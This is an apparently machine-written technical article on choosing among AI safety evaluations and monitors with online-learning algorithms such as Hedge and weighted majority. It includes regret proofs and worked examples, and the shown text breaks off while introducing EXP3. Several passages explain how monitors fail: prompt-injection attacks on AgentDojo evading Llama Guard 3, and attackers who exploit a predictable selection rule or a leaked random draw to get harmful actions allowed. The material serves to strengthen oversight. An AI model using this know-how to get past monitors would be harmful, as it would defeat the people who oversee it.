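# Choosing among safety evaluations and monitors of unknown reliability with online learning

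## Choosing among safety tests whose validity is unknown

Developers of AI systems use evaluations and monitors to look for dangerous behaviour. An *evaluation* is a test run on a model, usually before release, whose result informs a decision about that model. A *monitor* judges individual inputs, outputs or actions while the model is in use. A developer often has several of each and does not know which of them track real harm. Online learning, the branch of machine learning theory that studies decisions made in sequence, has methods for choosing among them. The best known, Hedge and randomized weighted majority, start with equal weight on every evaluation or monitor and adjust the weights as evidence arrives. Both have proven limits on how much worse the result can be than if the developer had relied on the best one from the start.

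Online learning textbooks call the members of the pool "experts", but "candidate" better describes a safety test that nobody has yet verified.

### Verdicts, errors and validity

A candidate's *verdict* is its output in a given case, such as "flag" or "allow". The *true outcome* is whether the action or model being judged was in fact harmful. A *miss* is a harmful case that the candidate allowed, and a *false alarm* is a harmless case that it flagged. A monitor makes these errors one action at a time, but a single miss by an evaluation can clear a dangerous model for release to everyone.

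Most evaluations give a score, and the developer has to decide what it means. The score may measure what a model can do (its capabilities) or how it tends to behave (its propensities), a distinction used in *Safe for Whom?* (2025). Someone then has to set the threshold at which the score counts as a warning, a step that is easy to neglect. For *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks (standard sets of prompts or tasks with a scoring rule). One of them saw no clear consequence attached to a good or bad score.

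A test is *valid* if it measures what its makers claim it measures. A consistent test can still be invalid. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, points out that a benchmark can return the same score every time while leaving out much of what it should cover. The survey distinguishes several kinds of validity. For someone choosing among tests, the most important is predictive validity, which means that the scores support claims about how the model will behave in deployment.

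### An audit of SWE-bench Verified

Validity is often unknown in advance because finding the flaws in a test can take more work than building it. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming ability, is a well-documented example. It consists of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. A model solves a problem only if its change to the code passes all of that problem's automated tests. The benchmark was already a repaired version of an older one. OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 original problems and published 500 that passed in August 2024. Developers of leading models then routinely reported their scores on it.

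Eighteen months later the company withdrew its support. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found material flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of those audited, the tests rejected working solutions over implementation details. One problem's tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had not requested.

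The auditors picked hard problems, so the 59.4% does not apply to the other 362. But even if all of those were sound, the roughly 82 flawed problems would make up 16% of the benchmark. Their bad tests lowered scores, while leaked answers raised them. Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce, for some problems, either the human-written fix or exact details of the problem statement, which means that it had seen them in training. The two effects cannot be separated using the headline figure alone (80.9% for the best model at the time).

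SWE-bench Verified measures coding capability, which is also relevant to safety. OpenAI describes tracking such capabilities as an important part of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling models that could cause severe harm. If a developer treats great programming skill as a warning sign, a test that rejects working programs produces misses. The replacement was only somewhat better. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later found serious flaws in about 30% of its 731 public tasks, according to NeuronFeed's news summary, *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*.

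### Evidence on safety evaluations

Programming tests check whether a program works, which has a definite answer. Safety evaluations measure vaguer things, such as bias or the refusal of harmful requests, and the evidence on their validity is worse.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. They reasoned that two benchmarks that both measure refusal should rank the same models in roughly the same order. This mostly held for capability benchmarks, but for benchmarks of refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, the correlations between rankings were often close to zero or negative. The way a benchmark scored its answers predicted its rankings better than the concept in its title did. One widely reported measure of bias correlated more closely with the reasoning benchmarks than with the other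 measures of bias. Desai and colleagues do not call the safety benchmarks badly built, because "refusal" may cover several distinct traits, each of which some benchmark measures well. That is fair, but it gives a developer little help in deciding which model is safer when two refusal tests disagree.

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, found signs of such a mixture within a single test. They examined four datasets that seem to measure the refusal of harmful requests. On three of them, nearly every model passed nearly every item, so scores barely differed between models. Scores on the fourth, HarmBench, did vary, but no single underlying trait explained which models passed which items. A statistical model with separate traits for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text predicted the results clearly better.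 A model's overall HarmBench score may therefore be a poor guide to how it handles any one of these three kinds of request.

Monitors have the same trouble when they move from one setting to another. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports results for Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta used in production. On a curated set of violations, it missed 15% and wrongly blocked 9% of harmless cases. On AgentDojo, whose attacks plant malicious instructions in the material an AI agent reads, it missed 46%, about three times the rate a developer would have expected from the first result, while its false alarm rate was nearly the same.

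*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that safety evaluations are still informative, and that the useful question is which claims a given result can establish. For example, a model that misbehaves on 1% of prompts would get through 520 independent prompts without a failure about once in 190 tries, so a clean result is strong evidence against a harm rate that high. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% would produce a clean result about six times in ten, so the same result is very weak evidence against that lower rate. Both calculations also assume that the test is valid, meaning that its prompts resemble real use and its grader recognises harm when it occurs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that performance on benchmarks does not reliably predict behaviour in the real world.

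Some developers have responded by setting published benchmarks aside. The industry participants Li and colleagues interviewed based their decisions on internal red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour), user logs and user feedback. Five interviews are a small sample, and outsiders can rarely check the internal methods. A developer with a dozen such methods still doesn't know which are reliable.

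### The choice as a repeated game

If nobody can settle validity beforehand, a developer can still learn from experience. Learning theorists model this as a game between a learner (the selection algorithm) and whatever process produces the cases. There are $N$ candidates and $T$ rounds, a *round* being one decision to which a candidate's verdict applies. The learner keeps a weight for each candidate. Each round goes as follows:

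1. Every candidate gives its verdict on the case at hand.
2. The learner picks one candidate at random, with probabilities in proportion to the weights, and follows its verdict.
3. A loss results. The *loss* of a candidate is the cost of following it in that round, on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. The learner changes the weights, taking trust away from candidates with high losses.

Something has to count as doing well in this game. An absolute standard is no use, because the cases might be so hard that every candidate fails. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, the standard book on the subject, put the difficulty this way: a theory that assumes nothing about how the sequence of events arises has no obvious baseline, so the experts themselves have to provide one. The learner's *regret* is its own total loss minus the total loss of the best single candidate in hindsight.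 If $\ell_{t,i}$ is the loss of candidate $i$ in round $t$, and $I_t$ is the candidate that the learner followed, then

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_{t,I_t}-\min_{1\le i\le N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_{t,i}.$$

The second term is the loss of the *comparator*, the candidate or strategy against which regret is measured. Because the learner picks at random, the theorems usually bound the expected value of $R_T$. Regret is *sublinear* when it grows more slowly than $T$, so regret per round tends to zero and the learner does about as well, on average, as the best candidate. Such a bound controls only the average. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, notes that single errors can still occur under this kind of guarantee.

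The strength of a guarantee depends on how the losses are generated. If they are *random*, each round is an independent draw from one fixed distribution, so a candidate's past losses are a fair sample of its future ones. If they are *adversarial*, past losses need not resemble future ones, and the guarantee has to hold for every possible sequence, including one designed to mislead the learner. *Experts with Lower-Bounded Loss Feedback* (2020) distinguishes two kinds of adversary. An oblivious adversary fixes all the losses before the game begins, while an adaptive one sets them as the game goes on and can react to what the learner has done. Regret is harder to interpret against an adaptive adversary, because the best candidate's recorded losses might have been different if the learner had followed it throughout.

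Guarding against adversarial sequences can mean higher regret on easier ones. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) observes that the worst-case regret bound, which grows like $\sqrt{T\log N}$, is often pessimistic, and that on easier sequences, simply following the current leader may keep regret constant. But that rule has no protection if the sequence is adversarial. Monitoring a deployed system involves some of both cases, since ordinary traffic looks fairly random, while inputs from an attacker probing for blind spots do not.

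### The two facts behind every loss

Step 3 of the game hides a large assumption. To compute a candidate's loss in a round, the developer needs its verdict and the true outcome:

| | Action was harmful | Action was harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Candidate flagged it** | no loss | false alarm |
| **Candidate allowed it** | miss | no loss |

The verdict identifies only the row and the outcome only the column, so the developer needs both to look up a loss. A developer who has both can work out the loss even of candidates that the learner did not follow. The textbook version of the game assumes full information, meaning that the learner picks one candidate and then sees the losses of all of them, as in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025).

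Either fact may be missing. If the developer runs only one monitor on an action, perhaps to save money or time, the other monitors' verdicts are missing. The developer can get them by running the other monitors in *shadow mode*, which means recording their verdicts without acting on them. The true outcome is harder to learn. Harm may surface months later or escape notice, and if a monitor blocks an action, nobody sees what the action would have done. An *audit*, an investigation that reveals the true outcome of a round, can fill some of these gaps, but audits are too costly to run on every round.

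### Many actions, few releases

The same formal game covers choosing a monitor for each action of an AI agent and choosing which evaluation to trust for each model release, but the first may involve thousands of rounds a day and the second only a dozen a year. With $N$ candidates and $T$ rounds, a worst-case regret bound of order $\sqrt{T\log N}$ gives a bound per round of order $\sqrt{\log N/T}$. For the same number of candidates, the guarantee per round is therefore about 29 times weaker after 12 releases than after 10,000 actions.

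Outcomes are also easier to check for monitors than for evaluations. An investigator can often establish whether one action deleted a file or leaked a password. Judging whether a model was dangerous to release means considering everything its users did with it, and if the evaluation led the developer to hold the model back, there is no public use to examine. Online learning is well suited to choosing monitors but poorly suited to choosing evaluations, unless the developer can break the release decision into many smaller cases with checkable answers.

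### A running example

In a hypothetical example, a developer has 8 monitors and watches an AI agent take 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. Each miss adds 1 to the loss and each false alarm adds 0.01, so 100 false alarms are as bad as one miss. The best monitor misses 2 of the harmful actions and raises 100 false alarms, for a total loss of 2 + 100 × 0.01 = 3. Never flagging anything would give a loss of 10, and flagging everything would give a loss of 99.9. A learner that finished with a loss of 7 would have a regret of 7 − 3 = 4.

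Accuracy would rank these options wrongly, because never flagging is correct on 9,990 of the 10,000 actions, while the best monitor is correct on only 9,898. Other popular scores err by favouring too much flagging. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark on which models judge whether records of agent behaviour are unsafe. Its headline metric, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right, and gives no direct credit for recognising a harmless record. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, answering "unsafe" every time scores 0.690, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results, all of which can tell the two kinds of record apart to some degree. A loss that penalises misses and false alarms separately avoids both problems.

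It also shows how much depends on the weights given to misses and false alarms. Suppose a monitor had the error rates that *What Can Be Enforced?* reports for Llama Guard 3 on the curated violations. Over the 10,000 actions, it would on average miss 1.5 harmful ones and raise about 900 false alarms. Its loss would be about 10.5, slightly worse than having no monitor. If false alarms were given half the weight, the loss would fall to about 6 and the monitor would be much better than none. The developer has to choose these weights, because they can't be learned from observed outcomes.

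## How weighted majority and Hedge choose

Once the developer has assigned losses to misses and false alarms, the learner needs a rule for weighting each candidate based on its past losses. The classic rules all assume full information and differ mainly in how much they reduce a candidate's weight when it makes an error.

### Halving, when one candidate is perfect

Suppose that one of 8 monitors never errs, but nobody knows which. *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) starts from the halving algorithm, in which the learner follows the majority verdict of the remaining monitors and discards any monitor that errs. When the learner makes a mistake, at least half of the remaining monitors made the same mistake and are discarded. At most four monitors remain after the first mistake, at most two after the second, and only the perfect one after the third. The learner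 therefore makes at most 3 mistakes, however many actions it judges. For $N$ monitors the limit is $\log_2 N$, so with 1,000 monitors the learner makes at most 9 mistakes.

Real monitors make mistakes. Even the best monitor in the running example raises 100 false alarms over 10,000 actions, so halving would probably discard it within the first few hundred actions. Given enough time, halving would discard all eight monitors and have none left to follow.

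### Weighted majority

Littlestone and Warmuth's remedy is to reduce a candidate's weight after an error instead of discarding the candidate. Every candidate starts with a weight of 1. In each round the learner compares the total weight of the candidates that flag the action with the total weight of those that allow it, and follows the side with the larger total. If that choice is wrong, the learner multiplies the weight of every candidate that was wrong by a fixed number $\beta$ between 0 and 1. Setting $\beta=0$ gives halving again.

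The proof that this works tracks the total weight, which starts at $N$. When the learner makes a mistake, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong side, and that part shrinks to $\beta$ times its size. The total therefore falls to at most $(1+\beta)/2$ of what it was. After $m$ mistakes by the learner, it is at most $N\left(\frac{1+\beta}{2}\right)^m$. If the best candidate has made $m^*$ mistakes, its own weight is still at least $\beta^{m^*}$, and the total can't be smaller than one of its parts. Hence

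$$\beta^{m^*}\le N\left(\frac{1+\beta}{2}\right)^{m},\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad m\le\frac{\log_2 N+m^*\log_2(1/\beta)}{\log_2\frac{2}{1+\beta}}.$$

With 8 monitors and $\beta=1/2$, the right-hand side is about $2.41\,(3+m^*)$. If the best monitor makes 20 mistakes, the learner makes at most 55. The size of the pool matters little, because doubling the number of monitors adds only 1 to the $\log_2 N$ term. Littlestone and Warmuth show that if $k$ monitors each make at most $m^*$ mistakes, $\log_2(N/k)$ can replace $\log_2 N$, so having several good monitors lowers the bound.

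The multiplier on $m^*$ is a more serious problem. Moving $\beta$ closer to 1 brings it down towards 2 but never below. So if the best monitor is wrong in 30% of rounds, the bound allows the learner to be wrong in 60% of them, which is worse than tossing a coin.

### What randomizing gains

That factor of 2 comes from the learner being predictable, so a better proof would not remove it. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show this with two candidates that give constant and opposite answers, which here would be a monitor that flags everything and one that flags nothing. If the learner's rule is deterministic, an attacker who knows it can predict the next verdict. The attacker sends a harmful action whenever the learner will allow it and a harmless one whenever the learner will flag it, so the learner is wrong in all $T$ rounds. In each round, one of the two monitors is right, so the better one is wrong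 in at most half of the rounds. If each error counts as a loss of 1, the learner's regret is at least $T/2$, which is not sublinear.

Randomized weighted majority avoids this by drawing the candidate to follow at random, in proportion to the weights. The attacker may know all the weights, but can't know the draw. At the start of the two-monitor example the weights are equal, so the learner has an even chance of being right whatever the attacker does. The learner now also updates the weights in every round, whether or not it made a mistake. Littlestone and Warmuth prove that its expected number of mistakes is at most

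$$\frac{\ln N+m^*\ln(1/\beta)}{1-\beta}.$$

For 8 monitors, $\beta=1/2$ and a best monitor with 20 mistakes, this comes to about 32, compared with 55 for the deterministic rule. As $\beta$ approaches 1, the multiplier on $m^*$ approaches 1 instead of 2. Over a long run, the learner's error rate can therefore get arbitrarily close to the best candidate's.

The guarantee holds only if the attacker's action in each round does not depend on that round's draw, though it may depend on earlier draws. If the developer generates the draws with a predictable seed, or the chosen monitor's identity leaks before the agent acts, the situation is the same as if the developer had chosen deterministically.

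The guarantee also bounds only the expected number of mistakes, and the actual number may be higher. Littlestone and Warmuth limit the excess under a stricter condition, which requires that the draws are fresh each round and that the sequence of actions does not depend on any of them. If $b$ is a bound on the expected number of mistakes, the chance of exceeding it by a fraction $a$ (between 0 and 1) is then at most $e^{-a^2b/3}$. With $b=32$, the chance of making more than 48 mistakes is at most about 7%. An attacker who watches what gets through and adjusts would break this stricter condition, but the bound on the expected number would still hold.

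### Hedge

Weighted majority counts mistakes, so a miss costs the same as a false alarm. Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting*, extended the method to any losses between 0 and 1 and named the result Hedge. A developer can therefore price a miss at 1 and a false alarm at 0.01, as in the running example. Every candidate starts with weight $w_{1,i}=1$, and in round $t$ the learner does the following:

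1. It computes each candidate's probability, which is its share of the total weight: $p_{t,i}=w_{t,i}\big/\sum_j w_{t,j}$.
2. It draws one candidate $I_t$ with these probabilities and follows its verdict.
3. When the losses are in, it updates every weight: $w_{t+1,i}=w_{t,i}\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_{t,i}}$.

The positive number $\eta$ is the *learning rate*. The higher it is, the more a given loss reduces a candidate's weight. Freund and Schapire write $\beta$ for $e^{-\eta}$, so a loss of 1 multiplies the weight by $\beta$, just as a mistake does in weighted majority. A learner that sees only the loss of the candidate it followed (*bandit feedback*) needs a different algorithm.

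### Five rounds by hand

Three monitors, A, B and C, watch an agent take five actions. To keep the arithmetic simple, a miss has a loss of 1, a false alarm has a loss of 0.5, and the learning rate is $\ln 4\approx1.39$. A miss then divides a monitor's weight by 4, and a false alarm divides it by 2. The table shows the weights and probabilities at the start of each round. The expected loss is the average of the three monitors' losses, weighted by the probabilities.

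| Round | True outcome | Losses of A, B, C | Weights of A, B, C | Probabilities of A, B, C | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | harmless | 0, 0.5, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 2 | harmful | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0.5, 1 | 0.40, 0.20, 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3 | harmless | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.57, 0.29, 0.14 | 0.43 |
| 4 | harmful | 0, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 |
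| 5 | harmful | 0, 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.0625, 0.25 | 0.62, 0.08, 0.31 | 0.31 |
| After 5 | | | 0.5, 0.0625, 0.0625 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | |

In round 1, B raises a false alarm and loses half its weight. In round 2, C misses a harmful action and its weight falls to a quarter. In round 3, A and B both raise a false alarm, and C's probability rises from 0.14 to 0.25 although its weight hasn't changed. A monitor's probability depends only on its losses relative to the other monitors, so if all three had raised the false alarm, no probability would have changed.

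Over the five rounds, the learner's expected loss is 1.55. Monitor A, the best of the three, lost 0.5, so the expected regret is 1.05. B and C finish with equal weights because each lost 2 in total. In Hedge, a candidate's weight depends only on its total loss so far, so an old miss counts as much as a recent one.

### Why the regret is bounded

Hedge's regret bound comes from tracking the total weight, as the proof for weighted majority did. Let $L_{t,i}$ be the total loss of candidate $i$ after $t$ rounds, $L^*$ the total loss of the best candidate after all $T$ rounds, and $\hat L$ the learner's expected total loss. After $t$ rounds, the total weight is

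$$W_t=\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{-\eta L_{t,i}},\qquad W_0=N.$$

The total is at least as large as the best candidate's weight, $e^{-\eta L^*}$. Taking logarithms gives a lower limit on how far it can have fallen:

$$\ln\frac{W_T}{W_0}\ge-\eta L^*-\ln N.$$

For an upper limit, consider a single round. The update multiplies each candidate's weight by $e^{-\eta\ell_{t,i}}$, so the total changes by the average of these factors, weighted by the probabilities:

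$$\frac{W_t}{W_{t-1}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_{t,i}\,e^{-\eta\ell_{t,i}}.$$

The right-hand side is the expected value of $e^{-\eta X}$, where $X$ is the loss of the candidate that the learner draws. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result in probability, covers this situation. For any random $X$ between 0 and 1,

$$\ln\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\eta X}\right]\le-\eta\,\mathbb{E}[X]+\frac{\eta^2}{8}.$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[X]$ is the learner's expected loss in the round. Adding up all $T$ rounds gives

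$$\ln\frac{W_T}{W_0}\le-\eta\hat L+\frac{\eta^2T}{8}.$$

The lower limit can't exceed the upper limit. Putting the two together and dividing by $\eta$ gives

$$\hat L-L^*\le\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The first term is the cost of starting without knowing which candidate is best, and it shrinks as the learning rate rises. The second is the cost of overreacting to single losses, and it grows with the rate. The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, at $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln N/T}$, and the bound becomes

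$$\hat L-L^*\le\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}.$$

For the five rounds above, $\ln(W_5/W_0)=\ln(0.625/3)\approx-1.57$, which lies between the lower limit of $-1.79$ and the upper limit of $-0.95$. The regret bound is 1.66, and the expected regret was 1.05.

The proof assumes nothing about where the losses come from. Freund and Schapire allow an adversary to choose them after seeing the learner's probabilities for that round. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi give essentially the same proof for a learner that averages the candidates' predictions instead of picking one candidate at random.

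The starting weights need not be equal. If candidate $i$ starts with a share $q_i$ of the total weight, $\ln(1/q_i)$ replaces $\ln N$ in the bound on regret against that candidate. Suppose a developer with 8 monitors and 10,000 rounds gives half of the starting weight to the monitor it trusts most and divides the rest equally, keeping the learning rate that suits equal weights. The bound is then about 68 if the trusted monitor turns out to be best and about 116 if another one does, compared with 102 under equal weights. Unequal shares are also sensible when the pool contains five versions of one monitor, which would otherwise start with five times the total weight of a monitor with a single version.

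### The matching lower bound

No algorithm can improve much on $\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$ for every possible sequence. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, who credit the result to *How to Use Expert Advice* by Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, prove it using coin tosses. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each action is harmful, separate tosses decide each candidate's verdict, and each error adds 1 to the loss. Any learner then has an expected loss of $T/2$. But some of the $N$ candidates will be lucky, and the luckiest has an expected loss below $T/2$ by an amount that approaches $\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$ when both $T$ and $N$ are large.

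The match is exact only in that limit. With 8 candidates and 10,000 rounds, the luckiest candidate comes out ahead by about 71, so no method can guarantee a regret below that, while Hedge guarantees at most 102. The best candidate in this argument is no more valid than the others, so some of the regret bound allows for luck that is visible only in hindsight.

### Ten thousand actions and twelve releases

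For the running example, with $N=8$ and $T=10{,}000$, the best learning rate is about 0.041 and the bound is

$$\sqrt{\frac{10{,}000\times\ln 8}{2}}\approx102,$$

or about 0.01 a round. The number of candidates again matters little. If the developer entered each of the 8 monitors at 10 different thresholds, making 80 candidates, the bound would rise only to about 148.

A regret of 0.01 a round equals the loss from one false alarm in the example, so the bound allows the equivalent of an extra false alarm on every action. The best monitor's total loss is 3, so Hedge guarantees a total loss of at most 105. Flagging every action would give a lower total, 99.9, so the worst-case bound is correct but not useful to this developer.

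For 12 model releases and 8 evaluations, the bound is

$$\sqrt{\frac{12\times\ln 8}{2}}\approx3.5,$$

or 0.29 a release. Suppose that every wrong release decision costs 1, whether it clears a dangerous model or holds back a safe one. A developer who tossed a coin for each release would expect 6 wrong decisions. Hedge's guarantee is the best evaluation's number of errors plus 3.5, so it beats the coin only if the best evaluation is wrong at most twice in 12 releases. Even if the best evaluation is never wrong, the bound leaves room for three or four wrong decisions, and one of them could be the release of a dangerous model. A cleverer algorithm would not change the picture, because with so few rounds the coin-toss argument still forces a regret of more than 2. Twelve outcomes are too few to tell eight evaluations apart reliably.

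### When the best candidate loses little

The worst-case bound is so weak for the 10,000 actions because Hoeffding's lemma adds $\eta^2/8$ in every round, even if no candidate lost anything. Most of the agent's actions are harmless, and most monitors allow most of them, so these charges are largely for rounds in which nothing happened. Freund and Schapire use a different inequality. For a loss $x$ between 0 and 1,

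$$e^{-\eta x}\le1-(1-e^{-\eta})\,x,$$

because the curve on the left lies below the straight line joining its end points. With this in place of Hoeffding's lemma, rounds without losses add nothing, and the result is

$$\hat L\le\frac{\eta L^*+\ln N}{1-e^{-\eta}}.$$

This is the bound for randomized weighted majority again, with losses in place of mistakes and $e^{-\eta}$ in place of $\beta$. If the developer knows $L^*$ in advance, setting $\eta=\ln\left(1+\sqrt{2\ln N/L^*}\right)$ gives the *small-loss bound*:

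$$\hat L-L^*\le\sqrt{2L^*\ln N}+\ln N.$$

The bound now depends on the best candidate's loss instead of the number of rounds. In the running example $L^*=3$, so the regret is at most about 5.6 instead of 102. The total loss is then at most about 8.6, slightly better than the loss of 10 from never flagging anything. For the 12 releases there is less to gain, since the bound would be $\ln 8$, or about two wrong decisions, even if one of the 8 evaluations were perfect.

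The improvement comes from a much higher learning rate, 0.78 instead of 0.041. When harm is rare, there are few misses to learn from, so each one has to change the weights a lot. At 0.041, a miss cuts a monitor's weight by only 4%, so a monitor that missed all 10 harmful actions would keep two thirds of its original weight, and the learner would have learned very little. At 0.78, each miss cuts the weight by more than half, and the same monitor would end with about 1/2,400 of its original weight.

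The developer can't know $L^*$ until the end. Freund and Schapire's method requires only an upper limit on it, but a loose limit weakens the guarantee. If the developer assumed that the best monitor would lose at most 10, the bound on total loss would rise from 8.6 to 11.5, which is worse than having no monitor. The developer could instead fix the learning rate at 1. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that the total loss is then at most $1.58\,(L^*+\ln N)$, or about 8.0 in the running example. This is lower than 8.6 because the square-root formula rounds up slightly. But the factor of 1.58 makes the bound weak when $L^*$ is large. If the best monitor lost 1,000 over 10,000 rounds, the bound would allow a total of about 1,585, while the rate tuned for the worst case guarantees at most 1,102. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi also describe a rate that adjusts to the smallest total loss so far, which requires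 no guess but roughly doubles the main term of the regret.

These guarantees are close to the best possible. Freund and Schapire show that any algorithm that guarantees a total loss of at most $cL^*+a\ln N$, for every pool and every sequence, must have a $c$ or an $a$ at least as large as Hedge's. They also note that no algorithm can improve the term $\sqrt{2L^*\ln N}$ by more than a constant factor.

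### When the number of rounds is unknown

A developer who wants the worst-case guarantee needs $T$, the number of actions the agent will take, to set the learning rate, but seldom knows it in advance. A rough guess is often enough. If the developer plans for 10,000 actions and the agent takes 40,000, the regret bound is 255, which is 25% higher than the 204 the ideal rate would give. The gap grows as the guess gets worse, and for a system with no planned end, any fixed rate eventually gives regret that grows in proportion to $T$.

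The *doubling trick* removes the need to guess the number of rounds. The learner sets its rate for a short period, then for one twice as long, and so on, resetting its weights each time. According to Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, this multiplies the bound by about 3.41, which raises it from 102 to 348. The resets also make the trick unattractive for safety monitoring. With periods of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, the learner would reset at round 8,192 and give its worst monitor the same weight as its best, despite more than 8,000 rounds of evidence.

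A better choice is to let the rate fall gradually, using $\eta_t=\sqrt{8\ln N/t}$ in round $t$. The developer stores each candidate's total loss and recomputes its weight in every round as $e^{-\eta_tL_{t-1,i}}$, so the learner never throws evidence away. The bound is

$$2\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{8}},$$

or about 204 for 8 monitors and 10,000 actions. It holds for every $T$ at once, so the developer can stop at any time and still have the guarantee.

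### Random losses and a clear winner

A falling rate has another advantage when the losses are random. Suppose that the best candidate's average loss per round is lower than the second best's by a gap $\Delta$. After enough rounds the best candidate pulls clear, the learner almost always draws it, and regret nearly stops growing. Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World*, give the best possible rate as $\log N/\Delta$, up to a constant factor, and credit Mourtada and Gaïffas with a method that achieves it while keeping the worst-case guarantee. (Their own algorithm, COMPASS-Hedge, adds protection relative to a trusted baseline.)

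With 8 monitors and a gap of 0.1, $\ln N/\Delta$ is about 21 however long the agent runs. A fixed rate tuned for 10,000 rounds is 0.041, which is too low to benefit fully from this gap. At that rate, a monitor that loses 0.1 more per round than the best one takes about 170 rounds to fall to half the best one's weight. The falling rate starts at about 4 and reaches 0.041 only at round 10,000, so it shifts weight away from clearly worse monitors early.

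However, the gap has to be large enough, and in the running example it is too small. The best monitor loses 3 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.0003 a round. Even a monitor that never flagged anything would lose only 0.001 a round, so the gap is only 0.0007. The formula gives about 3,000, far above the worst-case bound. The faster rate is more relevant to a stress test in which, say, half the actions are attacks, because monitors of different quality then differ clearly in almost every batch. But the monitor that does best on the stress test may not be the best one for ordinary traffic.

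### Drawing one candidate or averaging the verdicts

Littlestone and Warmuth also analysed a learner that uses the weighted average of all eight verdicts instead of following one monitor drawn at random. Suppose that each monitor gives a risk score between 0 and 1, that the learner may do the same, and that the loss is the distance between the score and the true outcome (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless). The averaged score then has the same guarantee as randomized weighted majority, but does not depend on a random draw. The same holds for Hedge with any convex loss, meaning one for which the loss of an average of two responses is never more than the average of their losses.

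An agent's action usually either runs or doesn't, so the average must become a yes-or-no decision. Flagging whenever the average exceeds one half is weighted majority, with its factor of 2. Flagging with a probability equal to the average gives an action the same chance of being flagged as drawing a single monitor and following its verdict.

The weighted majority vote can still do better on a particular sequence. In round 2 of the worked example, monitors with 60% of the weight flagged the harmful action, so a majority vote would have stopped it, while a random draw lets it through 40% of the time. Over all five rounds, the majority vote would have had a loss of 0.5, equal to the best monitor's, compared with an expected loss of 1.55 for random draws. A developer could reasonably prefer the vote on ordinary traffic, where nobody is trying to exploit the rule. But an attacker who finds an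 action that the majority wrongly allows can repeat it successfully until the weights shift. With random draws, each repeat may select one of the monitors that would flag it.

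## Feedback from every candidate, from one, or from audits

Hedge needs every candidate's verdict and the true outcome in every round. Producing verdicts takes computing time, and finding true outcomes usually takes an investigator's time. A developer who can't get all of them can still learn, but the guarantee weakens by an amount that depends on what is missing. For now, we assume that an investigation always reveals the true outcome, even for an action that a monitor blocked.

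### Running every monitor in shadow mode

One true outcome is enough to score every candidate in the pool if all their verdicts were recorded. A developer who follows one of eight monitors and runs the other seven in shadow mode therefore has full information and can use Hedge unchanged. In the running example, this takes 80,000 monitor runs instead of 10,000.

Scoring every candidate while acting on only one is common outside safety. *Managing Self-Learning Experts under Per-Round Budget Constraints* (Latypov, Suvorikova et al., 2026) describes recommendation services that score every request with all their candidate models, show the user one model's output, and log every model's loss against the user's response. Another of its examples is clinical decision support, where a physician follows one recommendation but can score all the models once the patient's outcome is known. Recommendation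 services learn outcomes with little effort, because users either click or don't. A harmful action by an AI agent often leaves no such signal, so somebody has to look for it.

A developer who stores the inputs along with the true outcomes can also add a monitor to the pool in round 5,000, run it on the earlier actions, and base its starting weight on the results.

### Running one monitor at a time

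Some monitors are too expensive to run on every action. If the developer runs only the monitor that the learner has chosen, the true outcome reveals only that monitor's loss (bandit feedback). The learner can't treat the missing losses as zero, or a monitor that it rarely chose would seem to have a low total loss just because its losses were rarely observed.

The standard algorithm for this case is EXP3, short for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation". It divides each observed loss by the probability of choosing that monitor:

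$$\hat\ell_{t,i}=\begin{cases}\ell_{t,i}/p_{t,i}&\text{if }I_t=i,\\[2pt]0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the learner chooses a monitor with probability 1/8 and the monitor misses a harmful action, the monitor's estimated loss for that round is 8. The large estimate compensates for the 7/8 chance that the learner would have chosen another monitor and not seen the miss. The estimate's expected value is the true loss, since $p_{t,i}\times\ell_{t,i}/p_{t,i}=\ell_{t,i}$. EXP3 then runs Hedge on the estimates.

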